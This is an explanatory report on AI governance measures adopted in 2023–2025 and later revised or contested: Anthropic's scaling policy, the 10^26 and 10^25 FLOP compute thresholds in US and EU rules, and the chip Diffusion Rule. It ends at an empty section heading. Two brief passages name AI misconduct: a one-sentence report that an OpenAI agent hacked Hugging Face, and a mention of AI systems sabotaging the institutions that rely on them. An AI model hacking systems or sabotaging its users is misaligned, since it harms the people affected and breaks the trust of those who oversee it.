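# AI governance ideas that were adopted quickly and later contested or revised

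## What was adopted, when, and how it changed

AI governance is the set of laws, official orders, company rules and international agreements that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence (AI) is built and used. A fairly small number of researchers at universities, think tanks, non-profit institutes and AI companies study what those rules should be, and they write largely for the officials and executives who make them. Ideas from policy research often take years to become law, if they ever do. But between September 2023 and January 2025, five ideas that researchers in or near the field had proposed became, in turn, a company policy, an executive order, a law, formal advice to a legislature and a binding trade rule.

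A new US administration undid two of the five ideas, and the company loosened its own policy. The European Union (EU) kept its numerical threshold while AI models outgrew it. The advice drew criticism and was never binding.

Two of the measures depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

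| Adopted | Measure | Who adopted it | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Responsible scaling policy: safeguards tied to what a model can do | Anthropic, an AI company | Company policy | Loosened in February 2026; version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 |
| 30 October 2023 | Reporting duties above 10^26 FLOP, in Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | Executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025; some state laws keep the number |
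| 13 June 2024 | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, in the AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Binding law | In force, with the number unchanged |
| 19 November 2024 | Call for a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI) | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Advice to a legislature | Advice only |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of advanced AI chips | US Department of Commerce | Binding agency rule | Unenforced from May 2025; the department rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026 |

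### Who has to obey, and what it takes to undo

The AI Act is binding law in every EU member state. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can change that threshold through a delegated act, a measure that alters details of an EU law without passing a new one. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, last updated in October 2026, the law already applies in part and will apply in full only in 2028. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties on the largest models since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates those models had 36 staff.

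The AI Diffusion Rule was also binding, though an agency made it rather than a legislature. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not taken the steps that a formal repeal requires, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from the audit office of the US Congress. The common description of the rule as withdrawn within four months is therefore accurate only about enforcement. The department formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, twenty-two months after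 publishing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the department kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips. The same document that repealed the other provisions added new controls, including one on data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

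An executive order is much easier to end, because the next president can undo it with a signature. It instructs federal agencies, and it can put duties on companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) accordingly opens by invoking the authority that the Constitution and the laws give the president. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article on the legal uses of training compute, calls this order the first living example of a compute threshold and notes that President Trump revoked it upon entering office.

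A company's policy binds it only as far as it chooses, unless a law or contract incorporates the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary and as a "living document", and its changelog lists nine versions in under three years. Employees, customers and critics can hold a company to a public promise, but they cannot stop it from rewriting the promise. Laws can also draw on these policies, however. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts frameworks of this kind among the foundations of California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models and of the EU's AI Act. A company can therefore loosen its own policy after legislators have borrowed from it.

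Advice to a legislature has the least force of all. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on relations with China. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the report made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should establish and fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to be first to AGI, roughly an AI system that matches humans across all cognitive tasks. Axios (2025) described the commission's annual report as a roadmap for Congress, but Congress is free to ignore it. In this case, "adoption" means only that an official body recommended the idea, and there is no later repeal to explain, only how the idea was received.

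How quickly a government withdraws a policy depends heavily on the policy's legal form, so speed is a poor guide to how badly the policy had failed. The same administration revoked the executive order with a signature but took a year and a half to repeal the Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would.

### Training compute, with one example worked through

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the developer feeds the model text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each batch adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, so another 4 FLOP.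 This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26, so the model fell under the European presumption but not the American reporting duty. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold and would have had to stop at about 4 trillion to stay under the EU one.

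The tenfold gap between the two regulators' thresholds was not large by the industry's standards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, the leading developers increase their compute tenfold in roughly a year and a half.

FLOP, a total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. The article compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second is like the car's speed. If 16,000 chips each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, they need about 69 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Half as many chips would need twice as long, but the total, which the thresholds refer to, would be the same.

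The rule of thumb is only approximate. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only that fraction. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data. The EU also counts computation spent on fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and on generating artificial training data, so a model whose main run ends just short of 10^25 may still exceed the EU threshold. Neither threshold counts inference compute, the computation that a trained model uses when it answers or acts.

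Regulators chose training compute as an easily measured proxy for dangerous capabilities, which are hard to measure. How well compute still tracks those capabilities is in dispute.

### Four reasons why a policy changes

People revise policies for different reasons, and the reasons have very different implications for whoever proposed the policy.

Sometimes the facts moved. A rule fitted the world when its makers wrote it, and then the world changed in a way they could not reasonably have been expected to see. Complaints about the EU threshold take this form at least in part. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that the number dated from 2023, that tens of models were about to pass it, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission had not committed to doing so. (This also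 shows that a good reason for a change and an actual change are separate things.)

Other policies were flawed from the start, and the objection that eventually ended or changed them could have been raised when they were adopted. A small example appears in Anthropic's account of its first year under its own policy, published in the policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026). The 2023 text called for tests with a safety margin wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company conceded that its techniques could not predict such a margin with any confidence. Nothing suggests that anyone could have done so in 2023 either, when Anthropic wrote the requirement.

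A policy can also change because a new administration takes office. A clear example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (May 2025), in which the official in charge rejected the previous administration's AI policies as "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The announcement also criticized the rule's design, saying it would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. New officials nearly always give reasons of this kind. The reasons may be good even when they come from opponents of the policy, but giving them does not show that they caused the change.

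Finally, an update may have been planned from the start. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Revising a threshold for those reasons would follow the law's original design. But a general promise to keep a document up to date covers any change, including the removal of its central commitment, so it seems fair to call an update planned only if the original text foresaw that kind of change.

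The reasons for revision overlap, and one of the five cases could fall under three of them. Anthropic's first policy, as GovAI summarises it, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, the summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that the company cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. The stated reason is a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on. The change may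 reflect new circumstances, if competition turned out fiercer than anybody had expected in 2023. It could equally reflect a design flaw, since the problem is familiar and does not depend on any discovery about AI. It could also be a planned revision, since Anthropic had said from early on that the policy would evolve.

Dates mostly distinguish a design flaw from a change in the facts. Policymakers could have known about a problem if critics made the decisive objection by the time the policy was adopted, but not if the objection rests on later events. The date of each objection therefore matters as much as its content in sorting the five cases by these four reasons.

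### The question about the research

If officials adopt research within months, and someone loosens or repeals the resulting policy a year or two later, what can we conclude about the research?

The early reversal of a policy doesn't by itself show that the research behind it was poor or not ready. A new government may drop a policy for reasons unrelated to the research. Even where the design was flawed, the flaw may have been introduced when a paper's proposal was turned into a rule. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, for instance, recommends thresholds only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, together with a mechanism for updating them. A legislator can adopt the number without either condition. But the fact that policies are normally revised doesn't excuse researchers who overlooked an objection that others were making at the time.

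Other fields can often set this question aside because they have better evidence. If a medical researcher recommends a drug, others can eventually compare the death rates of patients who took it and patients who did not, so it hardly matters how long the first official guideline survived. AI governance research is mostly about outcomes that have not happened yet. Anthropic's policy, for example, concerns weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and AI systems that sabotage the institutions relying on them. The commission's advice concerns a race to a technology whose arrival date can only be forecast. Some relevant events have begun to occur. Days before Stan's article on the EU's new powers appeared, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Such incidents provide evidence about security practice, but they are not enough to determine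 whether a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP makes a catastrophe less likely.

In the meantime, anyone judging the research has to rely on what can already be observed: whether its factual claims held up, whether it anticipated the objections, whether officials adopted it, and whether the policy lasted. The last two are the easiest to observe, but they are proxies too, and politics affects both. A revision also doesn't necessarily mean that experience showed the policy was wrong. Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments out of concern that a careful developer would pause while careless ones pressed on, a situation that it said "has not yet arisen". The company based this revision on a forecast, much as it had the first version.

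## The US compute threshold: Executive Order 14110 and the state laws that kept its number

Executive Order 14110 used training compute to decide which AI developers had to report to the US government. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* describes this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make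 the model behave harmfully.

Nobody can apply the last part of that definition to a model that does not exist yet. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and to update them regularly, and it supplied numbers to use in the meantime:

- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations of training compute;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of proteins or DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
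- for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with fast links between the machines.

Dividing the general threshold by the cluster's speed gives the time that a cluster at the reporting line would need for a training run of that size:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real clusters never reach their theoretical maximum speed. At 40 per cent of 10^20 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 29 days. The best AI chips of 2023 could each perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster needed something like 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. The rule therefore gave the government notice of any cluster that could complete a reportable training run within weeks, whether or not its owner had announced one. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose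 rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, with the same 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds as interim criteria.

The order only required companies to inform the government. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, quoted Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, as saying it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed its safety tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national security. A former general counsel of the US Air Force told Henshall that using it to compel disclosure was already very aggressive, though the companies were mostly cooperating with the government and seemed unlikely to sue.

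### Where 10^26 came from

The figure of 10^26 FLOP was in print by July 2023, in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might regulate the most capable models. The appendix covers how a law could define those models. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that there was no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous, so it offers options and no definite recommendation. The simplest option was to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. A developer can work out from its own plans whether such a rule will apply. Training on that scale would also have cost nearly $100 million or more in compute at 2023 prices, so anyone able to pay for it could presumably pay for compliance too.

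The same appendix also uses 10^26 as a possible floor below which models would be exempt. This is a more modest use of the number, because an exemption requires only evidence that smaller models are safe enough to ignore, whereas a trigger suggests, at least to the public, that danger begins above it.

Two months later, on 19 September, Alstott (2023) brought the number to Congress. His testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, drew on his work at RAND, a large policy research organisation, and his earlier posts at the White House. He proposed security requirements for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before". He also wanted the government to know about large computing clusters. The executive order followed six weeks later.

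At a briefing before the order came out, a White House official explained that the threshold was meant to exclude current models and probably cover the next generation, according to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, who attended the briefing and spoke to Henshall. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated at the time that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, had used a fifth of the threshold amount, and that training compute was doubling every six months. At that pace, the leading developers would have reached the threshold in about fourteen months.

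So the documented rationale concerns where the threshold sat relative to the largest models of 2023. None of these sources derives 10^26 from a measurement of danger. Doing so would have been difficult, given that *Frontier AI Regulation* reported no sign that any general model yet had sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

This left open what the threshold should track as AI progressed, and research papers differed on whether it should fall or rise. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned that better algorithms would extract more capability from the same compute, and suggested a threshold that declines by formula, as the law adjusts sums of money for inflation. A later paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), describes 10^26 as an emerging standard intended to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

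*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that algorithmic progress is worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, which is slower than the four- to fivefold yearly growth in compute itself. If both trends had held for the three years after October 2023, a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability would have needed to fall sixteenfold, to about 6 × 10^24, while one meant to stay just above the largest models would have needed to rise at least sixty-fourfold, to about 6 × 10^27. The order instructed the Commerce Department to update the conditions "as needed" but did not specify which of these aims to follow.

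### RAND, the policy fellows and the drafting

RAND's part in writing the order became a political issue, and the evidence of its role varies in quality. Politico first reported RAND's involvement in December 2023. According to DailyAI's summary of that report, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), RAND advised extensively on the order and helped draft it in the same year that it received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to AI companies. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that the organisation exists to research important topics and share its research with policymakers.

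In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, demanded documents from RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Cruz cited Politico for the claim that RAND staff, including its "senior information scientist", had supplied substantial written drafts, above all for section 4, which contains the thresholds. He acknowledged that RAND's spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is openly hostile and treats the order as a scheme to control speech, so it is best used for its citations, not its account of motives.

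Cruz wrote that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony, but the texts match only in part. Both use the 10^26 figure and call for large clusters to be reported. Alstott suggested reporting for clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips, while the order set the threshold about ten times higher. He also wanted independent assessments of frontier models and the option of holding back unsafe ones, whereas section 4.2 required companies to report on their own tests. If RAND wrote the first draft, these provisions were weakened considerably afterward.

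Cruz also objected to policy fellows with outside funding. Open Philanthropy helped fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with AI expertise in federal agencies and think tanks, and Matheny sat on its board. In 2024 letters to agencies, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Cruz argued that such fellows might be shaping policy for the benefit of their funders. According to the same article, the ties that Matheny and the White House adviser Ben Buchanan had to CSET do not show that a think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

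Alstott publicly proposed the number shortly before the order used it. According to a press report, RAND staff drafted parts of section 4, though RAND disputed the extent of their role. It is a plausible guess that the number came from RAND's drafts, but *Frontier AI Regulation* had already made 10^26 available to anyone working on the subject. The letter to RAND contains no evidence that a fellow chose any of the thresholds. Even a complete account of the drafting would not show whether the number was a good one.

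### The charge that the number was arbitrary

By September 2024, the people who had written such rules regarded the thresholds as an imperfect starting point for distinguishing the best existing systems from a more powerful next generation, according to *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. (The story mistakenly described 10^26 operations as a rate per second rather than a total.) Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety rules, said the measure was generally agreed to be the best available, but granted that critics had a legitimate point about thresholds "not capturing exactly what we want them to capture".

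Critics called the number arbitrary. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size. In a paper that July, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research division, had argued that compute thresholds lacked clear scientific support as a proxy for risk.

Calling the threshold "arbitrary" can mean that nothing special happens at exactly 10^26 operations, which is true and fairly harmless. *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, from LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, points out that governments draw lines through continuous quantities all the time. Companies also need to know whether a rule applies to them. Cravath (2026), a law firm's analysis, doubts whether FLOP is the right metric but holds that a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty.

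The word can also mean that nobody had shown a connection between this region of the scale and serious harm. This criticism is more damaging, and the number's origin supports it. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's first bill to use the threshold, partly answered it in a letter to Horowitz's firm. He wrote that developers had tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that a threshold of 10^26 excluded many models known to lack them. This is a good argument for exempting models below the threshold, and it doesn't assume that models above it are dangerous. But it depends on tests of the models that existed in 2024. A later model trained with the same compute and better algorithms might be more capable, so the tests would have to be repeated for each generation.

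In the same story, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face took a different view, saying that people had arrived at the metric in good faith before the 2023 order but that it was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models. He favored holding models to a higher standard the more they affect society, which depends on how widely people use them.

Within days of the order, experts also raised concerns about evasion. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall that a compute threshold might encourage companies to reach similar performance while staying below it. Regulators would also have had trouble detecting false reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the American and European thresholds both rely on figures from developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

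### The lower line for biology

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, and its origin is less clear. Neither Alstott's testimony nor the appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* contains such a threshold. For biological risk, Alstott proposed checks on companies that synthesise genetic material and on their customers.

One reason for a separate threshold is that a model trained mostly on protein data may be no use for writing essays but still help someone design a pathogen, with far less compute than a chatbot needs. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argued similarly in comments to the US standards agency NIST that specialised protein-design tools could help skilled people make biological weapons worse than natural pathogens. This reasoning supports a lower threshold but doesn't explain why it should be 10^23.

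Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey of nearly a hundred models, is the best evidence on how the biological threshold compared with existing models. One was clearly over the threshold: xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, had used about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the limit. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. The general threshold was just above the largest existing models, but xTrimoPGLM-100B had passed the biological one before the order was signed. Researchers at Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotechnology company had built the model, so it is doubtful that an American reporting requirement would have applied to it.

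Epoch AI also found a gap in the wording, because the lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Galactica, a language model whose training data included protein databases, had used more than 10^23 operations but was probably exempt because most of its data was text. A general model trained with 10^25 operations could be trained on every known protein sequence, roughly seven billion, without meeting either threshold's criteria. It might match or outperform a smaller, purely biological model whose developer had to report it.

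The threshold may also have been too high for some of the tools that worried SecureBio. Epoch AI later found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialised protein models, such as those that predict structure. If specialised tools are a large part of the risk, a single compute threshold for all biological models will mostly catch the protein language models instead. The first survey estimated that compute for biological models was rising eight- to tenfold a year, but Villalobos and Atanasov, who expanded the dataset to more than 360 models, reported fast scaling from 2017 to 2021 and a notable slowdown afterwards. A regulator that set the threshold by extrapolating the early trend would have expected many more reports than it would have received.

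### Revocation

The revocation came through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, President Trump's first day in office, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a notice to the Speaker of the House, confirms. (Some accounts, including Ansari's, name Order 14179, which followed three days later and set the new administration's AI policy.)

The stated reasons for revoking Biden's AI order were unrelated to compute. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked it along with many other orders, opens by accusing the previous administration of unpopular, inflationary, illegal and radical practices, and singling out diversity programmes and border policy. Republicans did object to the AI order specifically. Their 2024 election platform promised to repeal it as a hindrance to innovation, and Cruz's letter singled out the safety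 reports as the most alarming part. Those were objections to making companies report at all, so a better-chosen threshold would not have answered them.

The interim numbers were still in effect when the order ended, and the Commerce Department never finished the permanent reporting regulation it had proposed in September 2024. No public record names a model that a company reported under the order. In September 2024, according to the Associated Press, no publicly available model had crossed 10^26, though companies had probably begun building some that would. Because the duty covered planned and ongoing training, a company could have owed a report long before releasing anything. The government did not publish what it received. The threshold was a federal rule for less than fifteen months, and both the time and the public information were too limited to show whether this kind of reporting helps.

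### The number in state law

In February 2024, while the federal rule was still in force, Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but covered only models that also cost at least $100 million to train. *Frontier AI Regulation* had estimated a similar cost for 10^26 FLOP, so in 2024 the two conditions would have covered much the same models. As chips became cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted developers who could reach 10^26 for less than $100 million. The bill also dealt with people who build on somebody else's model, a problem the 2023 paper had raised. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model.

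The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He criticised the threshold in his veto message, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main difference was that its duties were lighter, which seems to be why he accepted the threshold. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

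| Measure | Compute test | Test of cost or size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost of at least $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
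| New York RAISE Act (signed 2025, later amended) | 10^26 | $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect January 2027 |

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold. Its fullest duties, including publishing a framework, apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A new laboratory with a very large model and almost no sales therefore has only the lighter duties, and a company without a frontier model has none, whatever its revenue. New York's legislature originally used a test of $100 million in compute spending, but the amended act adopted California's revenue figure.

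The revenue test identifies rich companies, which the compute threshold did by itself in 2023, when only a rich company could afford 10^26 operations. But revenue is an odd measure of the ability to comply. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors could easily afford a safety team before it sells anything.

Neither state law kept the executive order's separate threshold for biological models, so a protein model trained with 10^24 operations, which the order would have covered, falls outside both. California's law requires a state department to recommend each year whether to change the definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department cannot change them itself, and the legislature can ignore its advice.

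The federal government could still remove the number from state law. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that targets state AI laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal grants. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Neither effort depends on whether 10^26 is the right figure, and the revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not either.

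### Regulating developers, or measuring capabilities

The revenue test moves partway towards a different kind of rule, which would drop the compute test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that a law should apply to a developer because of the kind of company it is, such as one that spends a very large amount each year on AI research and development. The law should then cover the company's risky activities generally.

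Many of regulators' concerns are about the company more than any one model, such as how well it protects its weights, how it uses unreleased systems internally, and whether its managers listen to its safety staff. A developer cannot escape a test based on its spending by keeping each training run just below a compute threshold or by moving computation from training to a later stage. Such a test also exempts small companies without anyone having to estimate how many FLOP they use.

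A spending test would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Whether this matters depends on how expensive dangerous capabilities are to develop. If only the largest developers can produce them, annual spending and training compute will select nearly the same companies, and spending will probably be the sturdier measure. If a modest laboratory can produce them, which is SecureBio's concern about biological design tools, a spending test will miss that laboratory just as a 10^26 threshold would. Unlike the compute threshold, it also would not cover a company simply for training one unusually large model. Spending is also hard to measure consistently, since firms have some freedom in deciding what to book as AI research.

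The federal government has meanwhile turned to testing capabilities directly. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, instructs agencies to develop a classified process for testing how good models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order states that this part of it gives no authority for compulsory licensing.

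The 2026 order's benchmarks measure something much closer to the danger than a count of operations does, at least for hacking. But they give up the property that *Frontier AI Regulation* valued most in a compute threshold, that a developer can tell from its own plans whether the rule will apply. Under the order, a developer has to ask the government, and the benchmarks behind the answer are secret. That is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but a law with penalties would need a test that companies could apply to themselves. The state legislatures that wanted such a law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

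## The EU compute threshold: a number in law that was meant to be updated

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American one, and legislators added more provisions for exceptions and revisions. A company whose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train can argue that the model does not belong in the stricter class. The European Commission can add models trained with less compute to that class, and it has a legal duty to change the threshold when necessary. Negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, and three years later the Commission has not changed it.

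### How Article 51 works

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The provider is roughly the company that places the model on the European market. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

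In principle, a model's capabilities decide whether it belongs in the stricter class. Article 51 covers any general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. Because that evaluation is slow and open to dispute, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have those capabilities. This shifts the burden of proof to the provider, so the Commission does not have to show that a model above the threshold is dangerous, or even unusually capable.

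A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition. In the final Act, the two weeks can start before training ends, as soon as the provider knows that the model will pass the threshold. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, this argument must be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the stricter class.

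The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of other models in that category. An annex to the Act lists the criteria.

The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but it decides when that is, and the article sets no deadline. It adopts the delegated act by itself, and the act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within a few months.

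### From 10^26 to 10^25 in nine days

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no compute threshold, because it regulated AI systems by their uses. ChatGPT appeared days before the Council settled its negotiating position in December 2022. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes whether to regulate the underlying models as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the talks that followed.

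On 28 November 2023 the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, circulated a compromise text. That text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), already contained most of the mechanisms described above, but it set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's order of a month earlier. It also applied a second presumption to any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In a leaked version of 7 December, which Kutterer's analysis draws on, the threshold was 10^25 and the number of business users had become one of several factors the Commission could consider. Parliament and Council reached political agreement the next day.

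The change decided whether the threshold covered any model that existed at the time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Four released models were above 10^25 at the end of 2023. None was above 10^26 at the time of the deal, or even a year later, though two had passed it by April 2025, before the stricter duties took effect.

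The negotiators' reasons for cutting the number tenfold are not on the public record. Kutterer notes that the Commission guided this part of the agreement with material it did not publish.

The definition of high-impact capabilities is the clearest evidence of what the threshold was meant to capture. The November draft defined them as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general purpose ...", and the final Act kept that wording almost unchanged. The Commission's questions and answers similarly describe models that pose systemic risks because they are "very capable", or because they affect the EU's internal market significantly for other reasons. On this reading, 10^25 marked the leading group of models in 2023 and would have to rise as the most advanced models improved.

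The Act's definition of systemic risk implies a different basis for the threshold, because it refers to serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack in 2024 does not become harmless when a rival releases a larger one in 2026. The Act therefore contains two ideas of what the threshold should track, and they would lead to different updates.

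The updating clause changed during the negotiations. The Council's November text allowed the Commission to update the thresholds but did not require it to, and any update had to be made through implementing acts, which give member states more say than delegated acts do. The Spanish presidency admitted that it might have to concede delegated acts to Parliament in some places, and this was one of them. The final Act requires the Commission to update the thresholds and gives it more freedom in doing so than the governments had wanted.

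The Council's note called the approach "technology-neutral", meaning that it did not favour or burden any particular technique. Two years later, CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, described the reliance on one-dimensional numerical thresholds as a significant shift away from technology neutrality. CERRE seems to be right, because a rule that counts training operations treats two equally capable models differently if one developer trained more efficiently.

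### Two early objections

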